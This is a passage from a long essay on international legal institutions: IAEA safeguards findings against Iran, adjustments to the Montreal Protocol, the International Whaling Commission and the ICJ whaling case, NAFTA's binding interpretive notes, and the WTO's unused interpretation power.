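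Daniel Joyner, an American professor of international law, takes the opposite view. Under the same sentence, safeguards apply "in accordance with the terms of the Agreement", and nearly all those terms deal with declared material and facilities. Each agreement has two parties, the agency and a state, and the Board speaks only for the agency, so it cannot settle what the agreement means for the state. Joyner's side can also point to the Additional Protocol of 1997, a separate agreement that gives inspectors wider access and more information. The agency might not have needed another treaty if it already had the power to search for hidden material.

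The last objection is weaker than it looks, because a duty to check for hidden material does not by itself provide the means to do it. In 1995 the agency's staff separated the measures they proposed into those that existing agreements already allowed and those that needed new consent, and the Protocol contained the second group. Governments without the Protocol in force have not had to accept its wider access.

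Joyner's point about the two parties is harder to dismiss, but later practice has gone against him. Many of the governments bound by these agreements sat on the Board or endorsed its position elsewhere, and in 2000 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty adopted that position by consensus at their review conference. Few governments objected to the principle until the agency applied it to them. This is decent evidence of agreement under Article 31(3), though a country's objections would still count in a dispute over its own agreement. Unlike the Reagan administration with the ABM Treaty, the Board also announced its reading openly, in a body where other governments could object, and sought new consent for the powers it did not have.

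### The findings against Iran

Iran has had a safeguards agreement since 1974 and signed the Additional Protocol in 2003, but never ratified it. In 2002 an opposition group revealed two nuclear sites that Iran had not declared. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council the next year. Sanctions followed, and in 2015 a deal lifted most of them in exchange for limits on enrichment. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

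A separate dispute concerned older work. Inspectors found traces of processed uranium at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. The agency did not find Iran's explanations credible, and the Board passed several resolutions asking for better ones. The agency was applying the 1995 reading, under which it checks whether a state has declared everything as well as verifying the stocks it has declared.

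On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's repeated failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Britain, France, Germany and the United States had sponsored the resolution. Nineteen members voted in favour, three (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) voted against, 11 abstained and two did not vote.

The resolution passed with 19 votes, just over half of the Board. It would have failed under the rule of the OPCW's Executive Council, which requires two-thirds of all members, or 24 votes on the IAEA Board. A low threshold makes it easier to reach a finding, but it also makes it easier for the accused state to call the finding partisan, as Iran promptly did.

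Israel attacked Iran the next day. It had been preparing the attack long before the vote, but Iranian officials said the resolution had given it a pretext. On 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. At the start of July Iran put into force a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and the remaining inspectors left the country.

Britain, France and Germany then started the 2015 deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions, and the sanctions returned at the end of September over Russian and Chinese objections. Earlier that month, Iran and the agency had agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections, but Iran treated the return of sanctions as ending that agreement. On 20 November 2025 the Board voted 19 to three, with 12 abstentions, to demand that Iran provide information without delay about its enriched uranium and the bombed sites. Iran formally ended the Cairo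 agreement the same day.

By then the agency had lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, which it had been able to measure until just before the war. The inspectors had given the Board enough evidence to reach a finding, but they could work only as long as Iran let them in, and the Board could not force Iran to do so on its own.

### The court that nobody has used

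Both organisations have a route to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Under Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, two parties in a dispute can take it there by mutual consent. The Conference and the Executive Council can also each request an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it.

Article XVII of the IAEA's Statute sends disputes over the Statute to the ICJ if the parties cannot settle them by negotiation or agree on another method, and the agency may ask the court for advisory opinions. But most of the arguments described here are about safeguards agreements, which have their own clause sending disputes to three arbitrators, except when a government contests a Board finding that the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause giving the ICJ jurisdiction.

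Nobody has brought a case to the ICJ under either clause, and neither organisation has asked the court for an opinion. Russia's complaint that voting had replaced amendment would have suited the court, since it depends on the wording of two articles and needs no secret evidence. But Russia could not request an opinion alone. The Conference would have had to request it, and the majority had little to gain from asking because it had already won the vote.

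## The ozone treaty: limits tightened by vote

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the early 1970s, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy it. In 1985 governments agreed on a general convention that provided for research and cooperation but did not require cuts in CFCs. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 introduced required cuts. It entered into force in January 1989 and now has 198 parties.

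At their annual meeting, the parties can lower the treaty's central limits for everyone, including governments that disagree, without national ratification of the change. By contrast, New START's commissioners could move a deadline but could not have changed the limit of 1,550 warheads. The OPCW's members can add a chemical to a control list over an objection, but the ban on chemical weapons doesn't depend on that list.

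### How an adjustment works

Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* calls such a change an adjustment and bases it on expert advice. At least every four years, the parties must review the limits with help from expert panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the ozone layer, and another panel covers the effects of ultraviolet radiation. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel studies which uses of a chemical can switch to a substitute, how soon and at what cost. It has 19 members and over 150 volunteer experts, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026). The panels cannot set limits, but they give negotiators a shared estimate of what is feasible.

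Any party may then propose a lower limit or an earlier deadline. The Secretariat, a small UN office, must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the proposal, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting.

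Suppose 100 developing and 50 developed countries vote on a proposal, and 110 of the 150 are in favour. That is more than the required two-thirds, but the proposal fails if only 24 of the developed countries are among the 110, because it also needs a majority within each group. The 1987 rule instead required the two-thirds to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave the big users a veto. An amendment adopted in 1990 replaced that consumption test with the two majorities, so developing countries as a group can now block a proposal too.

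After the decision, the UN Secretary-General notifies every party. Article 2(9)(d), quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, makes the decision "binding on all Parties" six months later unless the parties choose another date. A party that objects cannot opt out, as members of the whaling treaty can. It can only leave the Protocol, with a year's notice, and the remaining parties must then stop trading in the controlled chemicals with it.

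The parties have never voted. A disputed committee election in July 2026 could have led to the first vote under the Protocol, but the head of the Secretariat, Megumi Seki, hoped to avoid one, and the parties settled the election by acclamation. The voting rule probably still matters, because a government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to bargain, as Russia did over the Novichok agents. But nobody knows whether a large country would obey a limit it had voted against.

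### From half to zero

The 1987 text required developed countries to cut their CFC use to 80 per cent of the 1986 level from mid-1993 and to 50 per cent from mid-1998. The parties could cancel the second cut by a two-thirds majority, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database.

The parties tightened the limits instead. In London in June 1990, they set limits of 50 per cent from 1995, 15 per cent from 1997 and zero from 2000. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990) also includes a promise to review the schedule in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it. The parties accelerated it in Copenhagen in November 1992. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting* (1992) sets limits of 25 per cent from 1994 and zero from 1996, except for uses that the parties agreed were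 essential.

For a developed country that used 100,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986, the three schedules allowed the following use, in tonnes:

| Year | 1987 text | After London | After Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80,000 | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| 1995 | 80,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| 1996 | 80,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| 1998 | 65,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
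| 2000 | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 485,000 | 245,000 | 50,000 |

The 1998 figure in the first column averages the two halves of the year. The London limits were briefly looser than the original text because they dropped the 20 per cent cut due in 1993, but the Copenhagen limits replaced them before this could affect 1994.

The Copenhagen adjustments cut 195,000 tonnes from what the country could have used under the London schedule, and its parliament had no vote on the cut. The London adjustments were adopted on 29 June 1990 and entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The Copenhagen adjustments bound every party from 22 September 1993, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. That was about ten months after the Copenhagen meeting and just over three months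 before the first new limit applied.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person had ten extra years to meet the limits. Even after the limit for developed countries fell to zero in 1996, factories there could still make some CFCs for these developing countries, up to 15 per cent of what the factories' home country had produced in 1986.

The parties have used the procedure many times since. In 2007 they moved the developing countries' deadline for phasing out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) from 2040 to 2030. HCFCs had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and do less damage to ozone.

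### What still needed an amendment

An adjustment can change only the numbers for chemicals that the treaty already controls. The London meeting therefore also adopted an amendment to add ten more CFCs and two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) shows that the parties also used the amendment to create a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs and to introduce the new voting rule, neither of which they thought they could do by adjustment.

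The amendment needed twenty ratifications. The parties had hoped to have them by 1 January 1992, but it entered into force only that August, seventeen months after the adjustments from the same meeting. It bound only the countries that had ratified it. The Copenhagen meeting followed the same pattern, with an adjustment for the chemicals already covered and an amendment to add HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide.

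The London Amendment gave countries a strong reason to ratify amendments. For each chemical, its definition of a "State not party" included any country that had not accepted the controls on that chemical. A government that ratified the Protocol but ignored an amendment could therefore lose the right to trade the newly controlled chemicals with countries that had ratified it. Eventually 197 parties ratified each of the first four amendments.

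The fifth amendment has been slower. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs and HCFCs in cooling equipment. They are powerful greenhouse gases but do not harm ozone, so it would have been hard to argue that a treaty on the ozone layer already covered them. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controls in 2009 (The Indian Express, *The Kigali Amendment at 10*, 2026). The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment on 15 October 2016, and it entered into force in January 2019.

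By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. The other 22 included Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine. The amendment bans trade in HFCs with countries that have not ratified it, but only from 2033, which may be why some governments have not hurried to ratify.

A sixth amendment looks distant. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed a study of nitrous oxide, which it called the last uncontrolled ozone-depleting chemical, but withdrew the proposal because the African countries needed to discuss it further among themselves. Bahrain and several other governments then objected to considering the chemical at all, because farming depends on it and they already had enough to do. Lesotho hoped to reintroduce the proposal at a later meeting.

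### When a party falls behind

Every party must report each year how much of each chemical it has made, imported and exported. Most compliance questions arise from these figures. The Secretariat can raise a discrepancy, another party can complain, or a party can report itself if it has tried to comply and failed. The party concerned normally has three months to reply to a complaint.

If the explanation does not settle the matter, it goes to the Implementation Committee. The committee has ten member countries, two from each of five regions, serving two-year terms, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026). The committee looks for an amicable solution and makes a recommendation, but only the full meeting of the parties can decide. The meeting can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the party's rights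 under the treaty.

Most cases end in a timetable, in which the government promises to reach a certain level by a certain year. The committee then checks its next reports. In November 2025 the parties asked Tajikistan for such a plan and told Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which had proposed to return to compliance by 2035, to revise its plan. A developing country that cannot comply because promised money or technology did not arrive has an extra protection. It can notify the Secretariat, and nobody may then start non-compliance proceedings against it over the matter until the parties have considered it.

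Russia's case in the 1990s was much harder. Its chemical industry was short of money after the Soviet Union broke up. In May 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine told the other parties that they could not meet the 1996 deadline and asked for more time. The committee treated this as a self-report and proposed that other governments help pay for Russia's phase-out. In return, Russia would supply better data and stop exporting CFCs and similar chemicals except to some of its former Soviet neighbours.

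Russia objected to the export limits at the meeting in Vienna that December. The parties recorded the objection but adopted the decision anyway, without a vote, so it was a consensus only in name. But Russia stayed in the treaty and kept negotiating over the money, which came through the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects. Donor governments later paid, through the World Bank, to close the Russian factories, and production ended in December 2000, nearly five years late. The export limits may have helped, but Russia probably would not have closed the factories so soon without the payments.

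For three decades the parties went no further than that. Then in November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs because it had repeatedly exceeded limits it had committed to. The suspension lasts until North Korea returns to compliance or the parties decide otherwise, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). The penalty is unusually practical because the customs offices of the other 197 parties can enforce it without North Korea's cooperation.

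At the same meeting, the parties couldn't fill the Eastern European seat on the committee. Some of the region's governments wanted to exclude five Central Asian countries from their group. Czechia nominated itself, Russia objected, and the session ran past midnight. The parties had to call an extraordinary meeting in July 2026, where they chose Azerbaijan in under an hour. The quarrel had little to do with ozone, but it shows that outside disputes can disrupt a committee of states.

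Under Article 11 of the 1985 convention, a country may also declare that it accepts the International Court of Justice (ICJ), arbitration or both for disputes that negotiation cannot settle. If the two sides have not accepted the same procedure, either can ask for a conciliation commission, whose findings do not bind them. Only a handful of governments have made the declaration, among them Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, and no ozone dispute has reached the ICJ. A court would have been little use against Russia in 1995, because Russia admitted it would miss the deadline and the argument was about who would pay.

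### Emissions that nobody had reported

A system that relies on governments' own reports can miss what governments don't know about or prefer to hide. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, reported that emissions of CFC-11, once widely used to make foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. According to the official reports, countries had almost stopped making it by 2010. Old fridges and buildings still leak CFC-11, but those leaks could not easily explain an increase, so somebody was probably making it again.

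The parties took up the question at a working group meeting in Vienna that July (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary of the 40th Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group*, 2018). By then the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the chemical. In 2019 scientists using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan traced about half of the increase, possibly more, to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories and prosecuted some producers, and global emissions soon fell back to about their earlier level.

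The parties never formally found China in non-compliance. They asked the panels for more analysis and asked China for information, which was enough once the measurements had made denial pointless. They were also lucky that the stations were downwind of the factories. Large parts of the world have no such stations. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the parties discussed building more at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali but could not agree on how host countries would run them.

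The parties already face a similar puzzle with HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making one of the HCFCs. The panels found in 2025 that emissions calculated from atmospheric measurements exceeded those that governments could account for by 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes. The Kigali meeting asked for more scientific work and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily. That is a weak response to a gap the parties have been discussing for several years.

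Other emissions are legal because the Protocol's definition of "production" leaves out feedstocks, chemicals that a factory uses up entirely in making other chemicals. The negotiators assumed that hardly any would escape. Reimann (2026) estimates that about 3.6 per cent escapes, compared with 0.5 per cent in the reference case, and that at this rate the ozone layer outside the polar regions and the tropics would recover about seven years later. In the projections MIT summarised, ozone returns to its 1980 level in 2073 instead of 2066. The parties postponed a decision on feedstocks in 2025. Because the exclusion is part of a definition in Article 1, ending it would probably take an amendment, though the parties can recommend better practices without one.

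### Why did it work?

By the Secretariat's count, the parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer responds slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades, and the Antarctic ozone hole varies greatly from year to year with the weather. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade because of an unusually strong ring of winds around the pole. A NASA researcher quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

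Supporters of the treaty attribute much of its success to its design. *Climate action whose time is here* (The New Indian Express, 2026) recalls that Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN's environment programme during the negotiations, called it a "start and strengthen" agreement. Governments accepted modest cuts in 1987, found they could manage them, and then agreed to more. Binding schedules also gave companies the confidence to invest in substitutes.

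The rival explanation is that the problem was easy to solve. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell the replacements. DuPont, the biggest of them, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, two years before the parties agreed on a phase-out. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries had already cut their use in the late 1980s by more than the Protocol required, so the treaty may largely have recorded what governments were willing to do anyway.

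Comparing chemicals is one way to test this, since the same institutions deal with all of them. The parties moved fast where substitutes were cheap, as they were for most uses of CFCs. Developed countries had to stop making halon 1301, a firefighting gas, in 1994, but aircraft still carry recycled stocks of it in 2026 because there is no good alternative. The parties have not yet agreed even to a study of nitrous oxide, which farmers cannot easily avoid emitting. The rival explanation therefore seems right about which chemicals the parties were prepared to restrict.

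Amendments are slower than adjustments. If the Copenhagen schedule had been an amendment, it would have bound governments at different times, some of them years after 1996, and companies could not have relied on one date. The HFC controls, which did require an amendment, took seven years to negotiate and two more to enter into force, and 22 countries are still not bound by them after a decade. HFCs were also a harder political problem, so the amendment procedure probably doesn't explain all of the delay. An adjustment procedure can save years when most governments already want to act, but there is little sign that it can persuade reluctant ones.

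Funding is part of both explanations. The parties wrote the Multilateral Fund into the treaty and stated there that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on it. But no voting rule could have made rich countries willing to pay, and they now seem less willing. The fund had $965 million for 2024 to 2026. For the next three years, the expert panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). The parties agreed in Kigali on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years. India has to freeze its HFC use in 2028, during the new funding period.

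## Whaling and trade: treaties with both a commission and a court

No ozone dispute has gone to court, so nobody knows how judges would treat a limit that the parties had tightened over one member's objection. Treaties on whaling, investment and trade offer better evidence, because a commission of governments runs each one and judges or arbitrators have also ruled on what it means.

### How the Whaling Commission changes its limits

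The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) followed decades of overhunting. Its preamble gives two aims, the conservation of whales and the "orderly development of the whaling industry", and governments have argued ever since about which matters more. Each party has one vote on the International Whaling Commission, which had 89 members in 2026.

The catch limits are in a Schedule, a binding part of the treaty that the Commission can amend by a three-quarters majority of the members voting. Amendments can protect a species, close an area of sea, shorten a season or cap the total catch. They must rest on scientific findings and may not assign quotas to particular factory ships.

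A government can opt out of an amendment, which the ozone treaty does not allow. It has 90 days after notification to object. One objection delays the amendment for everyone by another 90 days, during which other governments can also object. A late objection can extend this period slightly, because the others then have 30 days to respond. After that, the amendment binds every party except the objectors, who stay exempt until they withdraw their objections. During the delay, a country that was ready to accept a cut may change its mind when it learns that a rival has objected.

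For its first few decades the Commission consisted mostly of whaling countries and set catch limits too high to stop the decline of the large whale species. In the 1970s and early 1980s many governments with no whaling industry joined. In July 1982 the Commission voted 25 to seven, with five abstentions, to set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985/86 season. The proposal needed 24 of the 32 votes cast to pass.

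Footnotes to the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Schedule* (2018) record what the countries that resisted this moratorium did next:

| Government | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Objected | Not bound |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | Objected | Not bound |
| Peru | Objected, then withdrew the objection in July 1983 | Bound |
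| Japan | Objected, then withdrew the objection in stages during 1987 and 1988 | Bound until it left the treaty in 2019 |
| Iceland | Did not object, left in 1992, and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation against the moratorium | Regards itself as not bound; 18 governments objected to the reservation |

Australia later told the ICJ that Japan had given up its objection under foreign pressure, especially the prospect of American trade sanctions. If so, the United States used access to its market to deny Japan an opt-out that the treaty allowed. Iceland had missed its chance to object, so it left the treaty and rejoined on different terms.

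The moratorium was supposed to be provisional. The Commission promised to assess its effects by 1990 and consider other catch limits. But the zero limits have no expiry date, and changing them takes another three-quarters majority, so a little over a quarter of the voting members can keep them in place indefinitely. Before 1982, the same rule let a minority block restrictions on whaling.

The campaign group EIA UK's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland since 1986. The three countries relied on objections, Iceland's reservation, research permits and, in Japan's case, whaling from outside the Commission. The report still credits the moratorium with preventing the extinction of several species. The opt-out weakened the ban without making it useless, probably because only a few countries wanted to keep whaling.

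### Research whaling before the ICJ

Article VIII of the Convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions it "thinks fit". Whaling under a valid permit is exempt from the moratorium, and the permit holder may sell the meat.

Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic the season after the moratorium took effect for it. Over 18 years its ships killed more than 6,700 minke whales, one of the smaller species. In 2005 Japan started a second programme, JARPA II, under which it planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year.

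The Commission had no way to stop this. Its Scientific Committee reviews research plans but cannot refuse a permit, and it generally avoids adopting a majority view when its members are divided. In 2005, 63 of its participants declined to join the review of JARPA II because they had not finished assessing the previous programme. The Commission's resolutions are only recommendations. It can amend only the Schedule, so it could not vote to narrow Article VIII.

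Australia sued Japan in May 2010, and New Zealand intervened in the case. Both Australia and Japan had filed declarations accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction. Japan argued that Australia's declaration excluded the case through a reservation about disputed maritime boundaries, but the judges unanimously disagreed.

In *Whaling in the Antarctic*, decided on 31 March 2014, the International Court of Justice mainly had to decide whether Japan's JARPA II permits were "for purposes of scientific research". It also had to decide how closely to review a government's own answer to that question. Japan first argued that the Court could intervene only if its decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith, but near the end of the hearings it accepted that the decision had to be objectively reasonable.

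The judges asked first whether the programme involved scientific research at all, and then whether its design and implementation, including the number of whales killed, were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. They expected Japan to explain the objective basis for its decision, but they would not decide whether the research was important, whether another design would have been better, or whether whaling was right.

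### What the Commission's resolutions were worth

Australia also made an argument that bears directly on standing commissions. The Whaling Commission had adopted resolutions and guidelines on research permits. A 1995 resolution recommended killing whales for research only in exceptional circumstances, when researchers could not answer a critically important question in any other way. Australia argued that the resolutions were later agreements or practice under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention, and that lethal research was therefore lawful only if no other method would work.

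The judges thought Australia had overstated the resolutions' legal significance. Many had passed without the support of all the parties, Japan in particular, so they could not show an agreement of the parties. Others had passed by consensus, but these only asked governments to consider whether non-lethal methods were feasible and did not forbid lethal methods when alternatives existed. Twelve years later the court took the same approach to the right to strike, where a large majority's reading also did not amount to an agreement.

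The parties still have a duty to cooperate with the Commission, and Japan conceded that this meant giving the Commission's recommendations due regard. So the judges asked what Japan had done to consider non-lethal methods before it more than doubled the planned catch. Japan pointed to two documents. The first was a one-page summary of a disagreement in the Scientific Committee in 1997, eight years before JARPA II. The second, an unpublished 2007 paper about the earlier programme, called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of research. The judges found no evidence that Japan had studied the alternatives.

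Other evidence also counted against Japan. Its ships had killed about 3,600 minke whales since 2005 but only 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, although the plan depended on studying competition among the three species. Japan never revised the plan. It could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which together used data from nine whales. In 2012, the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency had told a parliamentary committee that the programme was needed for a stable supply of minke meat, which people prize as sashimi.

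The judges held, by twelve votes to four, that the permits did not qualify under Article VIII and that Japan had broken the moratorium. They ordered Japan to revoke the permits and issue no more for that programme. But they found, by thirteen to three, that Japan had met its duty to submit the plan for review.

Hisashi Owada, one of the four dissenters, thought the Convention left this kind of scientific evaluation to the Scientific Committee. But the Committee had been unable to agree on an evaluation for decades, and it had no power to act on a negative conclusion. The Court majority's approach seems a sensible division of labour. A majority of the commission could not rewrite the treaty by resolution, but a government that joined in a recommendation could not simply ignore it.

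### Japan's next programme and its departure

Japan cancelled its Antarctic hunt for the 2014/15 season. It then drew up a new programme to take 333 minke whales a year and no fin whales or humpbacks. In 2015 an expert panel convened by the Commission concluded that Japan had not demonstrated a need to kill whales for the programme. Japan went ahead with it that December.

Two months earlier, Japan had changed its declaration accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about research on, or conservation and use of, living resources of the sea, so Australia could no longer use the declarations to bring a second case over the new programme. The judgment had probably helped to cut the Antarctic catch, since the new target was much lower and Japan now had to give better reasons for it. But the judges had declined to define scientific research.

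Japan also tried to change the rules from within the Commission. At the 2018 meeting in Brazil, it proposed a package that would have allowed some commercial whaling again and made the Schedule easier to amend. The members rejected it by 41 to 27, and on 26 December Japan announced that it would leave. Under Article XI, notice given by 1 January takes effect on 30 June. On 1 July 2019 Japanese ships resumed commercial whaling in Japan's own waters, and Japan ended its Antarctic hunt at the same time.

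Opponents of whaling thus got the result in the Antarctic that Australia had sued for, but the Commission lost authority over one of the few countries still hunting whales commercially. Japan left partly because it had been trying to lift the moratorium for thirty years, and the 2018 vote showed that it was far short of the majority it needed. The ICJ ruling also removed one reason to stay by making the research exemption harder to use.

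The deadlock has continued since Japan left the Commission. At the September 2026 meeting in Hobart, Australia, Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. Grenada withdrew it on the last day, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts 2026). A proposed South Atlantic whale sanctuary, which Latin American governments first put forward in the late 1990s, also fell four votes short of the required three-quarters majority. The German newspaper Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* reports that two supporters, Finland and Luxembourg, were absent. It also reports that Iceland's government plans a bill for spring 2027 that would do more than any recent Commission vote, because it could permanently end commercial whaling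 in Iceland's waters.

### NAFTA: an interpretation that binds the tribunal

The whaling resolutions failed as agreed interpretations because Japan had opposed some of them and the rest called for too little. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), in force from 1994 between Canada, Mexico and the United States, avoided the first problem. Its Free Trade Commission, made up of the three countries' trade ministers, worked by consensus, so every party supported whatever it adopted.

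Chapter 11 of NAFTA let a company from one member country bring a claim against the government of another before a tribunal, normally of three arbitrators. The tribunal could order the government to pay damages. But Article 1131(2) made an interpretation by the Commission "binding on a Tribunal". This gave the three governments a much stronger power than the Vienna Convention does, since the Convention only requires judges to take the parties' agreement on interpretation into account.

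They used it on Article 1105, titled "Minimum Standard of Treatment", which promised foreign investors treatment in accordance with international law, "including fair and equitable treatment". On a narrow reading, this meant only the basic protection that customary law gives foreigners everywhere. Under a well-known 1926 decision, a government breached that protection only if its conduct amounted to outrage, bad faith or wilful neglect of duty. On a broad reading, a government also had to treat investors fairly in the everyday sense.

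The difference could decide a case. If a province changed its permit rules with little warning and a foreign company lost a factory site, the company might well persuade arbitrators that this was unfair, but would struggle to show that it was outrageous.

Some early tribunals favoured investors. In 2000 one ordered Mexico to compensate Metalclad, an American waste company, partly because the rules on building permits had not been transparent. In April 2001 another tribunal, hearing the timber company Pope & Talbot's claim against Canada, held that states had to treat investors fairly in addition to doing what international law required.

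The ministers answered less than four months later. The NAFTA Free Trade Commission's *Notes of Interpretation of Certain Chapter 11 Provisions* (2001), dated 31 July, presented their contents as a way to "clarify and reaffirm" the meaning of the chapter. They made three points about Article 1105:

- it prescribes the customary minimum standard for the treatment of foreigners;
- "fair and equitable treatment" requires nothing beyond that standard;
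- a breach of some other provision, or of another treaty, does not by itself breach Article 1105.

The notes also stated that nothing in NAFTA imposed a general duty of confidentiality on the two sides of an arbitration. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, an environmental research group that had studied Chapter 11 closely, called the chapter's investment provisions "controversial" in its *Note on NAFTA Commission's July 31, 2001, Initiative to Clarify Chapter 11* (2001). Many environmental groups feared that companies would use the provisions to attack health and pollution laws.

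### Interpretation or disguised amendment?

The text gave the governments' reading reasonable support. The article's title refers to a minimum standard, and the word "including" suggests that fair treatment is part of international law rather than an addition to it. But the article never uses the word "customary", and international law also includes treaties and general principles, so the ministers had narrowed the phrase. A formal amendment would have needed approval under each country's domestic procedures. *Fair and Equitable Treatment*, a law review note on the dispute, says the Commission clarified the article, but the note's full title refers to the article's "narrowing scope".

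The timing was harder to defend. All three governments faced claims under Chapter 11, and the notes applied to cases already in progress. In one, the Canadian company Methanex was suing the United States because California had banned a petrol additive made with the company's product. Robert Jennings, a former president of the ICJ who advised Methanex, argued that governments should not change the rules of an arbitration after reading the other side's pleadings. Canada also addressed the Methanex tribunal on the notes in its *Third Submission of Canada Pursuant to NAFTA Article 1128*. Article 1128 let a NAFTA government that was not a party to a case tell the tribunal how it read the agreement.

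The tribunals disagreed about whether the ministers had interpreted the treaty or amended it. The Pope & Talbot arbitrators, who were the most hostile, wrote in May 2002 that they would call the notes an amendment if they had to choose. They did not have to, because they found that Canada had breached even the narrower standard when its officials treated the company badly during an audit. They awarded the company about $460,000.

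In January 2003 the tribunal in ADF, a Canadian steel company's claim against the United States, took the opposite view. It said that no source on the meaning of a treaty was more authentic than the parties themselves. It also found nothing in NAFTA that allowed arbitrators to decide whether something the Commission called an interpretation was really an amendment. The Methanex tribunal agreed in 2005 that the notes were binding and added that the Vienna Convention allows parties to amend a treaty by agreement in any form. In 2010 the tribunal in Merrill & Ring, another timber case against Canada, thought the notes seemed closer to an amendment than an interpretation, but it applied them.

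No tribunal openly refused to follow the notes, so in that sense the Commission's power worked. The ADF tribunal's view is the more convincing one, because if arbitrators could set aside a binding interpretation whenever they found it too creative, the governments' control over the treaty would depend on the arbitrators' approval.

But the notes did not settle what customary law required. In 2002 the tribunal in Mondev, a Canadian developer's claim over a building project in Boston, accepted that Article 1105 meant customary law but held that custom had developed since the 1920s, partly through about two thousand investment treaties. The Merrill & Ring tribunal went further and considered fair treatment part of modern custom. Other tribunals still set a high threshold for a breach. The ministers had replaced one vague standard with another, and investors' lawyers continued the old argument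 under the new wording. A definition with examples or a list of prohibited conduct would have left less room for this, but the three governments would have found it harder to agree on.

The three countries later wrote the customary-law reading into the agreement that replaced NAFTA in July 2020. This time their legislatures approved it.

### The power that WTO members never used

The World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, has a similar power on paper. Under Article IX:2 of its founding agreement, only the members can adopt binding interpretations of the trade agreements. They do so in the Ministerial Conference, which normally meets every two years, or in the General Council, which acts between those meetings. An interpretation needs the support of three-quarters of all members, currently 125 of 166. For most of the agreements, the council that oversees the agreement must first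 recommend the interpretation. Members may not use this power to get around the rules on amendment.

WTO members have never adopted an interpretation under Article IX:2. In 1999, during a long dispute over bananas, the European Communities asked for one on the rules for retaliation, but the General Council did not adopt it. Part of the reason is the voting threshold, under which absent members effectively count against a proposal. Members also prefer to decide by consensus, which gives every government a veto. And by the time governments care what a clause means, some of them usually benefit from the existing reading and do not want to give it up.

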